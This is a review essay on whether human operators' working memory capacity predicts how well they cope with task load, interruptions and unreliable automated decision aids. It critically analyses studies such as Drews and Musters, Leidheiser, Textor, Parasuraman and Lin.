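OSPAN scores had almost no relationship with accuracy. The correlation was 0.04, and the standardized coefficient was 0.017 (p = 0.89) in a model that accounted for repeated trials by the same person. The scores did not predict response time either.

This is weak evidence against a benefit from higher capacity, mainly because the sample is small. With 21 people, a correlation of 0.04 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.40 to 0.46, which includes the correlations of 0.35 to 0.4 that Huang and colleagues found between working memory and flight performance. Amaddio notes that reliably detecting a medium-sized correlation takes 85 people.

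The task was also easy. Going from five call signs to seven lowered average accuracy only from about 95% to 93%, slowed responses by a fifth of a second and did not detectably change how hard people said they were working. Some participants made the task easier when seven of the thirteen call signs were theirs by listening for the six that were not. Accuracy was highest in the trial with five call signs and interference from the old list, perhaps because that trial always came after a practice run with five.

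Participants also did not have to rely on memory, because they could turn to look at the list of call signs on the cubicle wall. People with higher OSPAN scores looked slightly more often (r = 0.26), the opposite of what Amaddio expected. With only 21 people, a correlation this small could easily be chance. Amaddio reports it as significant, apparently because the analysis treats each person's four trials as separate observations. It is therefore weak evidence for a link with the second experiment by Zheng and colleagues, in which high-capacity people relied less on memory under time pressure.

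Another weakness is that participants moved through the span test's arithmetic and words at their own pace, so they had time to rehearse. The thesis also reports no OSPAN × load term, the equivalent of b₃. The analysis tested only whether capacity predicted accuracy overall, so even repeating it with a much larger sample would not show whether capacity matters more with seven call signs than with five.

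Whether seven items are a heavy load depends on what the items are. *Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload* describes an experiment in which people had to monitor and refuel three, five or seven simulated drones. Performance fell sharply from three to five and again from five to seven. The drones moved around the screen without labels, so each additional one was another object to track, whereas an additional call sign only adds a word to a list.

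The kind of load may matter as much as the amount. Yu, Chang and Yang (2014), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and workload capacity*, gave people OSPAN and then measured how efficiently they detected targets when two signals carried the same information. High scorers were more efficient than low scorers when one signal was visual and the other auditory. The advantage disappeared when both signals were visual, such as a colour and a shape, or two dots. These detection tasks are very different from flying drones, but they suggest that an operator who must combine a map with radio traffic might rely on working memory capacity more than one who only has to watch more dots.

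Other multitasking research has also found weak correlations. *Military experience predicts military multitasking better than laboratory measures in officer cadets* describes a study by Hilla and colleagues in which working memory correlated only weakly with cadets' performance on a simple flight simulation. However, the researchers measured working memory with digit span, which mostly tests storage, and they themselves wondered whether that was good enough.

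### Interruptions as a test of the mechanism

If higher capacity helps under load, it might be by helping people resume a task after an interruption. Drews and Musters tested this directly, though without automation. They gave OSPAN to 104 students at the University of Utah and kept the 51 who scored in the top or bottom quarter. The two groups' average absolute scores were about 59 and 15.

The students moved a cursor across a grid towards a goal. In each trial they saw a set of instructions, such as "Turn left" and "Forward 2", and planned which to use and in what order. Then they marked where they expected the cursor to end up. Finally they carried out the plan with the instructions covered, so they had to remember where each one was. The easy version required five of seven instructions, the moderate one six of eight and the difficult one seven of nine. In two-thirds of the trials, a short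 n-back or OSPAN task interrupted them just before they carried out the plan.

Drews and Musters distinguished two kinds of error. A planning error was the distance between the predicted position and the best achievable one. An execution error was the distance between the predicted position and where the cursor actually went. The averages per trial were as follows.

| Errors (low scorers / high scorers) | Easy | Moderate | Difficult |
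|---|---|---|---|
| Execution, no interruption | 0.8 / 0.7 | 0.9 / 0.8 | 1.1 / 0.9 |
| Execution, interrupted | 1.7 / 1.7 | 2.2 / 1.8 | 2.8 / 2.0 |
| Planning, no interruption just before | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.67 / 0.59 | 0.93 / 0.64 |
| Planning, just after an interrupted trial | 1.3 / 1.1 | 2.1 / 1.3 | 2.5 / 1.4 |

The execution errors don't clearly show that working memory capacity matters more on harder tasks. After an interruption, the two groups did equally well on the easy version, but low scorers made 0.8 more errors on the difficult one. The gap was significant only in the difficult condition, but that doesn't show that the gaps differed from one another, and the interaction between capacity and difficulty was not significant for execution errors. Each combination of capacity and difficulty had only eight or nine students. Drews and Musters conclude that low scorers are more vulnerable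 to interruptions. The direct test would be the interaction between capacity and interruption, and they report no significant interaction in their first experiment.

Planning errors provide better evidence, because the interaction between capacity and difficulty was significant (p = 0.03 over all trials, and 0.02 for trials just after an interruption). This result slightly weakens the idea that capacity helps people resume tasks, since the instructions were on the screen while the students planned and they weren't trying to recover anything from before the interruption. They were combining several moves in their heads to find the best route, which is closer to comparing automated advice with raw data than to remembering a battery reading. Drews and Musters suggest that expecting another interruption may also have impaired planning.

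High and low scorers also approached the task differently. About three-quarters of high scorers memorized each instruction along with its position, while about three-quarters of low scorers memorized only the positions of the instructions they planned to use. Memorizing only positions is less work, but after one wrong click the person has to guess. High scorers were also more likely to use special squares that moved the cursor automatically, which reduced the number of instructions needed but complicated the planning. Perhaps high scorers did better simply because they chose better methods.

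Drews and Musters tested that possibility in a second experiment, in which 48 new students, again from the top and bottom quarters, used each memory strategy for half of the trials. Without interruptions, memorizing everything, the demanding strategy, reduced errors by about 0.5 for low scorers and 0.6 for high scorers. With interruptions, it reduced errors by about 0.8 for high scorers and had no effect for low scorers. This interaction was significant (p < 0.01) and is the best evidence in the paper that capacity matters more under strain.

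Both experiments left out the middle half of the students, so the gaps look larger than they would across a whole workforce.

### Declining less or merely starting higher

An interaction can also appear because of how researchers score performance. As an invented example, suppose a high scorer's odds of handling a target correctly are always three times a low scorer's, and each step up in load divides both people's odds by 19. Their odds fall by the same proportion, but the percentages of targets they handle correctly can fall by very different amounts.

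| Load | Low scorer | High scorer | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 95% | 98% | 3 |
| Heavy | 50% | 75% | 25 |
| Extreme | 5% | 14% | 9 |

At the light load, both people are near the ceiling, so the high scorer has no room to show an advantage. Someone who tested only the light and heavy loads would therefore conclude that capacity protects people from load. Both people end up near the floor at the extreme load, so testing only the heavy and extreme loads would lead to the opposite conclusion. Amaddio's participants, who were right more than 90% of the time, were near the ceiling even at the higher load, which could hide both a real benefit of capacity and a real interaction between capacity and load.

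Researchers can check for this by analysing accuracy as log-odds instead of percentages, and by testing at least three loads, none of them trivially easy or impossibly hard. Neither scale is right for every purpose. If people die when a target is missed, a difference of 25 percentage points matters more than a difference of 3, whatever the change in odds. But a claim that high scorers resist load better, rather than just performing better in general, is much more convincing if it holds on both scales.

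Ratios provide a rough version of this test for the results from Drews and Musters. On the difficult version, interruptions added 1.7 execution errors for low scorers and 1.1 for high scorers, but multiplied the two groups' errors by similar amounts, about 2.5 and 2.2. On the easy version, they multiplied high scorers' errors by slightly more than low scorers'. Much of low scorers' apparent vulnerability to interruptions could therefore come from making more errors to begin with. The planning result holds up better when compared as ratios. Just after an interrupted trial, low scorers made 1.2 times as many planning errors as high scorers on the easy version and 1.8 times as many on the difficult one.

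Measurement error makes the question harder still. To find out whether high scorers decline less, a researcher in effect correlates capacity with each person's decline, which is the difference between two imperfect scores. If the two scores are equally reliable and equally spread out, the reliability of the difference is

(reliability of each score − correlation between the scores) / (1 − correlation between the scores).

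If performance scores at two loads each have a reliability of 0.70 and correlate at 0.50, the difference between them has a reliability of only 0.40. A true correlation of 0.30 between capacity and the decline in performance would appear as about 0.17, even with a capacity test as reliable as the automated OSPAN. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 280 people, compared with about 160 for an equally strong link between capacity and performance at a single load. Amaddio had 21 participants, and Drews and Musters analysed 51 and 48.

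## Does it help people cope with automation errors?

Automation errors, like heavy task load, make a supervisor's job harder. If checking the automation's advice against raw data depends on working memory, people with low capacity should accept bad advice more often.

Rovira, Pak and McLaughlin (2017), in *Effects of individual differences in working memory on performance and trust*, found the lumberjack effect in their experiment. Incorrect automation did the most harm to people with lower working memory ability, who also trusted the automation more. The participants were cadets at a military institution, according to Textor's (2020) master's thesis at Clemson University, *The Effects of Increasing Degree of Unreliable Automation on Older Adults' Performance*.

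The cadets worked on a simulated drone mission. *The Effects of Age and Working Memory Demands on Automation-Induced Complacency* (Leidheiser, 2016), another Clemson thesis, used the same simulation. A grid shows three friendly units, three enemy units, three decoys and a headquarters. The participant picks the friendly unit and the enemy unit that are closest together, and distance from the headquarters breaks ties. Meanwhile, a new radio call sign appears every five seconds, and the participant clicks a button whenever it is "Hunter-6".

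The automated aid is a table beside the grid. With information automation, the lower degree, the table lists the distances for all nine possible pairs, and the participant has to find the shortest. With decision automation, the higher degree, it shows only the best three pairs, with the shortest distance at the top. When the aid is wrong, the distances in the table don't match the grid. The grid stays on the screen, so participants can always catch the error by judging the distances directly, but they have only a few seconds to do it.

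### Older adults

Pak, McLaughlin and colleagues (2016), in *The effect of individual differences in working memory in older adults*, found that higher degrees of automation helped older adults when the automation was correct and did them no extra harm when it was wrong. The lack of extra harm is surprising, because working memory capacity declines with age and older adults should therefore be especially vulnerable to wrong advice. Participants with higher working memory ability did better than the others when the automation was correct, but everyone did poorly when it was wrong. In this study, capacity seems to have helped people use good advice but not cope with bad advice.

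Leidheiser compared 40 students (average age 18) with 42 older adults (average age 70). Everyone took the automated OSPAN, which Leidheiser scored by the absolute method. The students averaged 38 points and the older adults 23, a difference of about one standard deviation. Each person then completed 160 trials of the targeting task, with an aid that was right 80% of the time. Students had 10 seconds per trial and older adults had 20. The table shows how often each group chose the best pair.

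| Type of aid | Students, correct advice | Students, wrong advice | Older adults, correct advice | Older adults, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information automation | 63% | 40% | 62% | 39% |
| Decision automation | 80% | 44% | 73% | 44% |

Wrong advice hurt both age groups about equally. Leidheiser found that, after allowing for age, OSPAN scores explained only 1.3% of the variation in complacency with the decision aid, which was not significant. But older adults with higher scores were more accurate overall, by about 6 percentage points for every 15 OSPAN points (about one standard deviation). OSPAN scores did not significantly predict the students' accuracy.

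Textor replaced the drones with taxis, because civilians might find a military task confusing, and added an even higher degree of automation that recommended a single pair. The 83 participants were again students and older adults. OSPAN scores correlated with accuracy among the students, at 0.30 to 0.34 in three of the conditions, but not significantly among the older adults. This is the reverse of Leidheiser's result.

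### Reasons for the disagreement

The reversal between the two theses could easily be due to chance. With a sample of 40 people, a researcher would detect a true correlation of 0.30 slightly less than half the time. If capacity helped both age groups modestly, a researcher who tested two groups of that size would often find a significant result in one and not the other. Textor's three significant correlations had p-values between 0.025 and 0.048, and none would remain significant after correcting for even three tests.

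Neither of these sets of correlations says much about errors anyway. Both theses correlated OSPAN with accuracy over all the trials, and the aid was right on 80% of them, so

overall accuracy = 0.8 × accuracy with correct advice + 0.2 × accuracy with wrong advice.

A 10-point advantage for high scorers would raise their overall accuracy by 8 points if it occurred only when the advice was correct, but by 2 points if it occurred only when the advice was wrong. Leidheiser's result for older adults therefore fits well with Pak and colleagues' finding that capacity helped older people use correct advice. The two results may not be independent, though. Leidheiser co-wrote the paper by Pak and colleagues, which came out in the same year, and at least some of the older participants may be the same people.

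Leidheiser's measure of complacency has a more serious problem. It starts from the difference between a person's accuracy with correct advice and with wrong advice, because someone who relies heavily on the aid should do well when it is right and badly when it is wrong. But making good use of correct advice can also produce a large difference. For example, if capacity helped only when the advice was correct, people with more capacity would show a larger difference even though they did no worse with wrong advice.

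| Invented example | Correct advice | Wrong advice | "Complacency" |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scorer | 85% | 45% | 40 points |
| Low scorer | 65% | 45% | 20 points |

Both people handle wrong advice equally well, yet the high scorer appears twice as complacent. In Leidheiser's data, people with higher OSPAN scores scored as slightly more complacent, although the difference could be chance. The measure also included the difference in response time between wrong and correct advice from the decision aid. On average, people took almost exactly as long with both, so this half of the measure may have added mostly noise.

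A better analysis would compare a person's accuracy with wrong advice to the same person's accuracy unaided. Neither thesis had a condition without automation, as both acknowledge. The students' accuracy fell from 80% with correct advice to 44% with wrong advice, but if they would have scored 44% unaided, the wrong advice did not lower their accuracy and the correct advice raised it by 36 points.

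Leidheiser suggests that OSPAN failed to predict complacency partly because there was little complacency to predict. This is only half convincing, because people differed widely in how they handled wrong advice from the decision aid, with a standard deviation of about 31 percentage points. Each person saw 16 such trials, over which chance alone can produce a standard deviation of at most 12.5 points, so there were clearly real differences to predict. However, the higher degree of automation did not make people worse at handling errors, so there was no lumberjack effect for working memory capacity to reduce, as it had in Rovira and colleagues' study.

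The degree of automation may explain some of this. Leidheiser and Pak and colleagues used the same two degrees, and even the higher one left people to choose among three pairs. When Textor's automation gave a single recommendation, with only three taxis and three customers to match, accuracy with wrong advice was 64%, compared with 75% for the three-pair version. The drop was about the same in both age groups, although the older adults had lower OSPAN scores. Textor infers from this that something other than working memory causes the lumberjack effect. That inference is shaky because age groups also differ in other ways, such as how cautious they are and, in this experiment, how much time they had.

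Extra time may matter a lot in this task because it lets a person who forgets a distance look at the grid again. Older adults in Leidheiser's study took about twice as long per choice as the students and caught wrong advice just as often. Under the students' time limit, older adults might have caught far fewer errors, with low scorers among them catching the fewest.

Another possible explanation is task load. Rovira and colleagues varied it by putting either three or six units on each side, which makes nine or 36 possible pairs. Pak and colleagues and Leidheiser kept the load low throughout. Leidheiser regards this as a major limitation, since researchers mostly see complacency when people are busy. But when Textor used six taxis and six customers, the lumberjack effect disappeared instead of growing. Textor suspects that the heavier load was too hard for civilians, while the cadets were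 more comfortable with a military task. This is plausible, but Textor proposed it after seeing the results, and no experiment has tested it by giving cadets and civilians the same version of the task.

The result from Rovira and colleagues remains the most direct evidence that working memory capacity helps people cope with automation errors. It depends on a three-way interaction among working memory, the automation's correctness and the degree of automation. The closest follow-ups have not reproduced it, but they don't refute it because they changed the age range, the load and the outcome measure all at once.

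### Noticing, checking and overriding

Getting the right answer despite wrong advice takes several steps. Suppose the table lists two units as 3 kilometres apart, but they are 6 kilometres apart on the grid. The participant has to notice that something looks wrong, check the distance, and then override the aid by choosing a different pair. Any of these steps can fail on its own. Someone may notice a discrepancy but have no time to check it, or check it and then defer to the computer anyway.

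Leidheiser and Textor analysed people's final choices and how long they took, but this can't distinguish people who never noticed an error from those who noticed it and followed the aid anyway. A wrong choice might also be the person's own mistake rather than a result of following the aid. Counting only the wrong choices that matched the recommendation would separate the two. One of Textor's aids had a button for viewing the distances on which the recommendation was based. A record of who pressed it, and when, would have shown whether people with high OSPAN scores check more.

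Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012), in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, did record checking, but they studied genes instead of memory scores. Dopamine beta hydroxylase is an enzyme that converts dopamine into norepinephrine, and both chemicals affect how the front of the brain works. People whose genes give them low levels of the enzyme should have more dopamine relative to norepinephrine. The group had earlier linked one variant of the enzyme's gene to accuracy in remembering locations, but not to performance on a spatial attention task. They therefore predicted that people with low enzyme activity would resist automation bias better.

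They tested the genes of 795 people and selected 50 with the variants for low enzyme activity and 50 with the variants for high activity. The participants did an earlier version of the targeting task, in which an aid recommended one pair of units. They could click a button to see the distances behind the recommendation. They completed 50 trials without the aid, then 50 with an aid that was always right, then 200 with an aid that was right 80% of the time. The table shows their accuracy without the aid and with the 80% reliable one.

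| Group | No aid | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low enzyme activity | 83.9% | 90.8% | 86.5% |
| High enzyme activity | 82.5% | 90.6% | 75.4% |

The groups were equally accurate when the advice was correct, but differed by 11 percentage points when it was wrong. The study also included a condition without the aid, so the effect of wrong advice is clearer than in the Clemson theses. Compared with working unaided, the high-activity group was 7 points less accurate when the advice was wrong, while the low-activity group was slightly more accurate. Practice probably improved both groups' results with the aid, since the trials without it always came first.

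The low-activity group also checked wrong advice more than twice as often as the other group. Both groups rarely checked correct advice, and did so at about the same rate. Participants had to decide whether to check before they could see the distances that would show the advice was wrong, so they probably glanced at the map, saw that the recommended pair looked too far apart, and clicked the button to make sure. The low-activity group may therefore have noticed wrong advice more often. A stronger habit of checking is a less likely explanation, because that group should then have checked correct advice more often too.

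The experiment is indirect evidence about working memory capacity, because Parasuraman and colleagues had no memory scores for these 100 people and could not tell whether the gene affected bias through memory or in some other way. They preferred the memory explanation because of their earlier results. Each link in that explanation, from gene to enzyme to brain chemistry to memory to decisions, could be weaker than it looks.

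The size of the genetic effect is another reason for doubt. The genetic groups differed by roughly 0.7 standard deviations in accuracy when the advice was wrong, which accounted for about 12% of the variation. Much larger genetic studies have since found that a single common variant usually accounts for far less than 1% of the variation in a psychological trait, and results from small studies of hand-picked genes have often failed to replicate. Parasuraman and colleagues noted weak and inconsistent findings for another dopamine gene and called for a larger replication. Their experiment is more useful for its method of recording checks than for its claim about the gene. Giving a hundred people OSPAN and the same task would test the memory explanation directly.

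### When a second failure follows the first

A person who notices one failure promptly can become so absorbed in it that they respond late to the next, a delay researchers call cognitive lock-up. Jipp (2016), in *Reaction times to consecutive automation failures*, examined whether this delay depends on working memory and sustained attention, the ability to stay attentive over a long period.

*Personnel selection, training could mitigate effects of cognitive lock-up in automation operators* (Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, 2016) describes a study by Jipp in which 85 students aged 18 to 39 monitored displays similar to those in an Airbus A320. The autopilot failed first, and for some participants an engine failure followed. Jipp recorded how quickly people reacted to each failure and gave them standardized tests of sustained attention and working memory.

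People reacted more slowly to the second failure than to the first. Those with better working memory or better sustained attention reacted faster to both failures. These advantages were small for the first failure and larger for the second, as Jipp had predicted.

This pattern makes sense if the second failure demands more of memory. While turning to the engine, the person has to remember the autopilot problem and what remains to be done about it. Someone who finds that hard may finish with the autopilot first. But the working memory assessment in *Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures* also covered mental flexibility, and flexible people should find it easier to switch between problems regardless of their memory capacity. The result therefore does not show that OSPAN would predict lock-up equally well.

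The growing advantage could also reflect proportional slowing, like the interruption errors in the study by Drews and Musters. If low scorers always take 20% longer than high scorers, they might need 6 seconds instead of 5 for the first failure and 12 instead of 10 for the second. Repeating the analysis with the logarithm of reaction time would test this.

Jipp's experiment concerns a different kind of error from the targeting studies. Participants monitored aircraft functions that stopped working, and did not have to judge whether a recommendation was good. Reacting quickly to a failed engine requires noticing it and shifting attention to it, but not distrusting a plausible answer, so a person could react quickly to failures and still be poor at questioning bad recommendations.

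### Trust before and after an error

Rovira and colleagues found that people with lower working memory ability trusted the automation more. This could explain why wrong advice hurt them more, since a person who trusts an aid has less reason to check it. In the genetic study, the group that resisted wrong advice reported less trust in the 80% reliable aid, and participants who trusted the aid more tended to check it less (r = −0.64).

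However, extra trust may be a sensible response to lower ability. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time. Someone who would get 60% of the choices right alone, and can't tell when the aid is wrong, does best by always following it, while someone who would get 90% right alone would do worse that way. The first person will fail every trial with wrong advice and look strongly biased, but will still score 20 points higher overall than they would alone. High trust among low scorers is a problem mainly where the aid's rare mistakes do much more harm than ordinary ones, such as directing fire at friendly troops.

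It is also unclear how well trust ratings predict behaviour. The attitudes of Leidheiser's older adults suggested they would be more complacent than the students, but they relied on the aid no more than the students did. In the air traffic study by Griffiths and colleagues, people who trusted the automation more than others did were no worse at resolving the conflicts it missed. When a person's trust was a point above their own average, they were more likely to resolve those conflicts, by a factor of 1.36. Perhaps trust rose when a session was going well. Trust ratings can also fail to match reliability. Textor's participants gave the information aid an average trust rating of 40 out of 100 and the two decision aids about 48, although all three were right equally often.

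An operator who catches an automation error must decide how much to keep using the aid. Too little trust leads to disuse, and too much makes the same failure more likely. Ku (2024), in *The Effects of Individual Differences in Working Memory on Trust*, measured people's trust before, during and after a series of automation failures. Nothing in the automation's behavior was meant to restore trust, so any recovery came from the participants themselves.

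Working memory did not significantly predict how much trust people recovered, but people with higher fluid intelligence recovered more. People with better attention control trusted the automation more before any failure. This is in some tension with Rovira and colleagues' finding that people with lower working memory trusted automation more, because attention control and working memory capacity are usually positively correlated.

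Working memory may still matter for recovery despite Ku's result, because it overlaps so much with fluid intelligence. Suppose the two correlate at 0.6, and recovery correlates at 0.3 with fluid intelligence and 0.2 with working memory. In a regression that includes both, fluid intelligence gets a standardized coefficient of 0.28 and working memory only 0.03. A fairly small difference in how strongly two related abilities correlate with recovery can therefore make one of them look useless.

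Regaining trust in an aid after it fails is reasonable if the evidence shows that it is working properly again, but a mistake if the fault is still there. To tell these cases apart, an experiment would have to compare people's trust with the aid's actual reliability after the failures and record whether people followed its advice.

Designers can also try to repair trust by having the automation give an explanation or an apology. In *The Effect of Workload on Trust Repair*, Lester (2024) used a multitasking simulation to compare messages meant to persuade through careful thought with messages meant to persuade through simpler cues. Messages that rely on simpler cues should suit busy operators, who have little working memory to spare for an explanation. As predicted, the effectiveness of these messages did not depend on workload, but neither kind of message worked better than the other immediately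 after a failure.

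## How do task load and automation reliability combine?

A reliable aid makes a busy shift easier, but its rare mistakes can come when the operator has the least time to catch them. As automation improves, working memory capacity could matter less because the aid takes over the work that overloads people. It could instead matter more because mistakes become rare and unexpected, so only people with spare capacity still know the situation well enough to notice one.

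Deciding between these predictions requires an experiment that varies both task load and reliability and measures working memory capacity. Rovira and colleagues found that wrong advice did the most harm to cadets with lower working memory ability. They varied task load, but their main result concerned the degree of automation.

### Two-person teams

McKendrick and colleagues had two-person teams supervise drones in a simulated air defence task, with two task loads and three levels of aid reliability. Teammates typed messages to each other in a chat window, where the aid's advice also appeared. Performance declined as the load rose, but less so when the aid was reliable. This interaction was significant on every performance measure.

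The researchers had predicted that higher working memory capacity would also offset the effects of a heavy load. They reported that teams with higher spatial working memory, averaged over the two members, performed better, and that this average predicted performance better than the other measures of team memory. This advantage could be the same at both loads, in which case it would not show that capacity protects against load. The paper's abstract does not report a three-way interaction among load, reliability and working memory, which would show whether capacity protects people from load mainly when the aid is poor.

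The spatial result is still interesting, because so much of the information in this task came as text. It supports the idea that symmetry span might suit drone supervision better than OSPAN, with its letters and sums. I would want a second sample before choosing a test on that basis, though, since the best of several predictors in one experiment is often not the best in the next. -- 

An average also doesn't show how the two members differ. Two middling scorers can have the same average as one excellent scorer and one poor one, but the second pair might do better if the stronger member takes charge of the map.

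Teams also performed better when they exchanged more messages about enemy locations or more friendly remarks, and worse when they wrote more words. Long messages add to the load because they take time to read, but struggling teams may also have more to discuss.

### Why better automation shrinks the gap between people

Part of the relationship between capacity and reliability is plain arithmetic. The earlier formula for overall accuracy with an 80% reliable aid extends to any reliability, r:

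accuracy = r × accuracy when the aid is right + (1 − r) × accuracy when it is wrong.

Two hypothetical supervisors, Mira and Joel, are both 95% accurate when the aid is right. When it is wrong, Mira is 70% accurate and Joel 50%.

| Reliability of the aid | Mira's overall accuracy | Joel's overall accuracy | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 86.25% | 79.25% | 7 |
| 80% | 90% | 86% | 4 |
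| 95% | 93.75% | 92.75% | 1 |

When the aid is wrong, Mira's advantage over Joel is 20 points in all three rows. The overall gap shrinks only because there are fewer errors to handle. A researcher who finds that capacity predicts overall performance with a poor aid but not with a good one has therefore learned little about how people behave. For the overall gap to stay at 4 points with the 95% reliable aid, Mira's advantage on wrong advice would have to grow to 80 points.

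Overall accuracy can be misleading when task load is added. Suppose a heavy load lowers Joel's accuracy with wrong advice from 50% to 40% and leaves Mira's unchanged. The overall gap between them grows from 4 points to 6 with the 80% reliable aid, but only from 1 point to 1.5 with the 95% reliable one. An analysis of overall accuracy could therefore show a three-way interaction among capacity, load and reliability, even though the load reduced Joel's accuracy with wrong advice equally for both aids. Analysing the trials with wrong advice separately avoids this mistake.

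The example also assumes that capacity makes no difference when the aid is right. If capacity mainly helps people use good advice, as Pak and colleagues found among older adults, its overall benefit should grow slightly as automation becomes more reliable.

The same formula gives the reliability at which an aid becomes better than no aid:

r = (unaided accuracy − accuracy when the aid is wrong) / (accuracy when it is right − accuracy when it is wrong).

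If both supervisors are 80% accurate unaided, Joel needs an aid that is right at least 67% of the time, while Mira benefits from any aid that is right more than 40% of the time. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that an aid can be worse than none when its reliability is below about 70% to 75%. This estimate is a useful rule of thumb, but the threshold depends on the person as well as the aid.

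The threshold also depends on task load. Suppose a busy shift lowers Joel's unaided accuracy to 65% and his accuracy with wrong advice to 40%, but he still uses correct advice as well as before. His threshold falls to 45%. An aid that is right 60% of the time would hurt him on a quiet day but help him on a busy one.

### When people adjust to reliability

People may treat advice differently as its reliability changes. In the Recommender experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, participants with a detailed display caught fewer bad plans when the aid was usually right. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) found almost no such adjustment in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*. Their 96 participants monitored three automated displays at once, which were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable, under both low and high workload. Participants were worse at detecting failures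 under high workload, but they detected them about equally well at all three reliability levels.

Eye tracking offers an explanation. It showed that participants divided their attention roughly equally among the three displays throughout the experiment, which Foroughi and colleagues interpret as system-wide trust. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* describes this as the theory that people treat several aids as a single entity, so that one unreliable aid lowers their trust in the others.

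Dividing attention equally among the displays is probably inefficient. Suppose three displays each handle 100 events and fail on 30, 15 and 5 of them, and a person catches 60% of the failures on each. The person misses 12 failures on the worst display and only 2 on the best, so looking more often at the worst display would probably catch more failures. But the person must first work out which display is worst, and remembering three error records while monitoring also takes up working memory. People with high working memory capacity might therefore direct their attention better, although this is a conjecture.

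The type of failure made a much larger difference. Participants failed to detect automation misses about 2.5 times as often as false alarms. Two aids with the same reliability can therefore leave very different numbers of errors undetected. For example, an aid that is 90% reliable makes 20 errors over 200 cases. If people overlook 20% of false alarms and 50% of misses, they overlook 4 of those errors when all are false alarms and 10 when all are misses. Working memory capacity may also matter more for misses, since nothing on the screen prompts the operator to look.

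Reliability changed people's behaviour in one experiment but not the other. Gegoff and colleagues gave each person a single aid, so there was only one level of reliability to learn. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may help explain the difference. In each of their two experiments, 36 students had two seconds to judge whether a shape was more like a circle or an ellipse. On some trials an avatar suggested an answer. One avatar was right 82% of the time and another 50%, which is chance level when there are only two answers.

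In the first experiment, students worked with one kind of aid per session. They were more accurate when the reliable avatar's suggestions were correct than when they were wrong, but whether the unreliable avatar was right made no detectable difference, apparently because they had learned to ignore it. In the second experiment, the aids appeared in random order. Answers on difficult shapes were still more accurate with the reliable avatar, but when the researchers analyzed correct and wrong suggestions separately, which avatar made the suggestion had no significant effect. The arithmetic above can explain both of these results, because people who treat every suggestion alike will still do better with an aid that is right more often.

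Accuracy depended more on whether the advice was right when the task was difficult. In the first experiment, accuracy was 8 points higher with correct suggestions than with wrong ones when the shapes were difficult, and 4 points higher when they were easy. The true difference may be larger, because Zhang and colleagues excluded four students who were less than 50% accurate on difficult shapes when the reliable avatar was wrong. They judged that these students weren't engaging with the task, but some may have been following bad advice, which is the behaviour of interest here. The shape stayed on the screen until the student answered or ran out of time, so the task put little demand on memory. The experiment therefore shows that difficulty and reliability interact, but not that working memory capacity is involved.

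Learning an aid's reliability is harder still when it changes without warning. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses data from 60 people whose aid started at 75% or 90% reliability and then lost 0, 5 or 10 percentage points. People were more likely to report a failure when the loss was larger or they had monitored for longer. When the loss was small, they were less likely to report a failure if the aid had started at 90% rather than 75%.

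This is slightly surprising, because a loss of 5 percentage points adds an average of five errors per 100 trials in either case, and five extra errors should be easier to notice when the aid normally makes 10 than when it makes 25. People may watch a reliable aid less closely. Or they may report a failure once they have seen a certain number of errors, whether or not the error rate has changed. They would reach that number sooner with an aid that starts at 75% reliability.

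### Busy people may follow the aid less

Lin (2017), in *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation*, found that operators tended to follow an automated aid less when they were busier. We might expect the opposite if a reliable aid reduces the harm from a heavy load. In the experiment, 101 students each supervised four simulated drones for an hour. Their two main tasks were counting the diamonds among other symbols on an image and deciding whether an aid had correctly marked enemy tanks for attack. Recommendations in both tasks were right 80% of the time.

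Lin kept the frequency of these two tasks constant and varied the load by changing the number of other events, such as status lights, radio calls, chat messages and pairs of digits to compare. One group had 102 of these events in the hour and the other had 820.

| Average over the two main tasks | Low demand | High demand |
|---|---|---|
| Workload rating for the whole session, out of 100 | 46.2 | 57.1 |
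| Accuracy | 80.9% | 77.1% |
| Recommendations followed | 75.5% | 73.0% |
| Items never opened | 3.9 | 8.4 |

The difference in following the aid was borderline overall (p = 0.051) but larger in the tank task, where the rate of following it fell from 75.4% to 70.5%. In *Overload and automation-dependence in a multi-UAS simulation*, Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2019) had expected people to save effort by depending more on the aid when they were busy. They conclude that explaining the effects of overload requires understanding people's strategies as well as the limits of their attention.

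Part of the apparent independence may come from how Lin measured it. For half of the students, the aid could act only with their approval. If one of these students let a recommendation time out, Lin counted it as not followed. Busy students left more items unopened, so some of the decline may reflect neglect rather than a decision to overrule the aid.

The accuracy figures are also less impressive than they look. Someone who accepted every recommendation would be right 80% of the time. The low-demand group did barely better than that, and the high-demand group did worse. The averages for the tank task make it possible to estimate what went wrong, because the students had only two options. Let a be the share of correct recommendations they accepted and b the share of wrong ones they rejected. Ignoring items that timed out,

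accuracy = 0.8a + 0.2b

recommendations followed = 0.8a + 0.2(1 − b).

Accuracy in the tank task averaged 75.7%, and students followed 72.9% of recommendations. These figures imply that students accepted about 80% of correct recommendations and rejected about 57% of wrong ones. Compared with accepting everything, they gained about 11 percentage points of accuracy by catching wrong recommendations but lost about 16 by rejecting correct ones. Disuse reduced accuracy more than automation bias did, though a commander might gladly accept that loss if the rejected recommendations included attacks on friendly tanks.

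The link between personality and behavior did depend on load, although Lin and colleagues did not measure working memory capacity. Under high demand, more conscientious students followed fewer recommendations in the tank task (r = −0.37) and left fewer items unopened (r = −0.29). Neither relationship appeared under low demand. Lin and colleagues suggest that these students were taking charge themselves, but they were not detectably more accurate. The study tested many correlations, so a few could easily have reached significance by chance.

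The same research group also ran a two-hour version of the simulation with a lighter task load and 131 participants. The aid was right 60% of the time for some participants and 87% for the others. Again, personality had no more relationship with performance than chance would produce. This could be because conscientiousness matters only under a heavy load, or because the earlier correlations were flukes.

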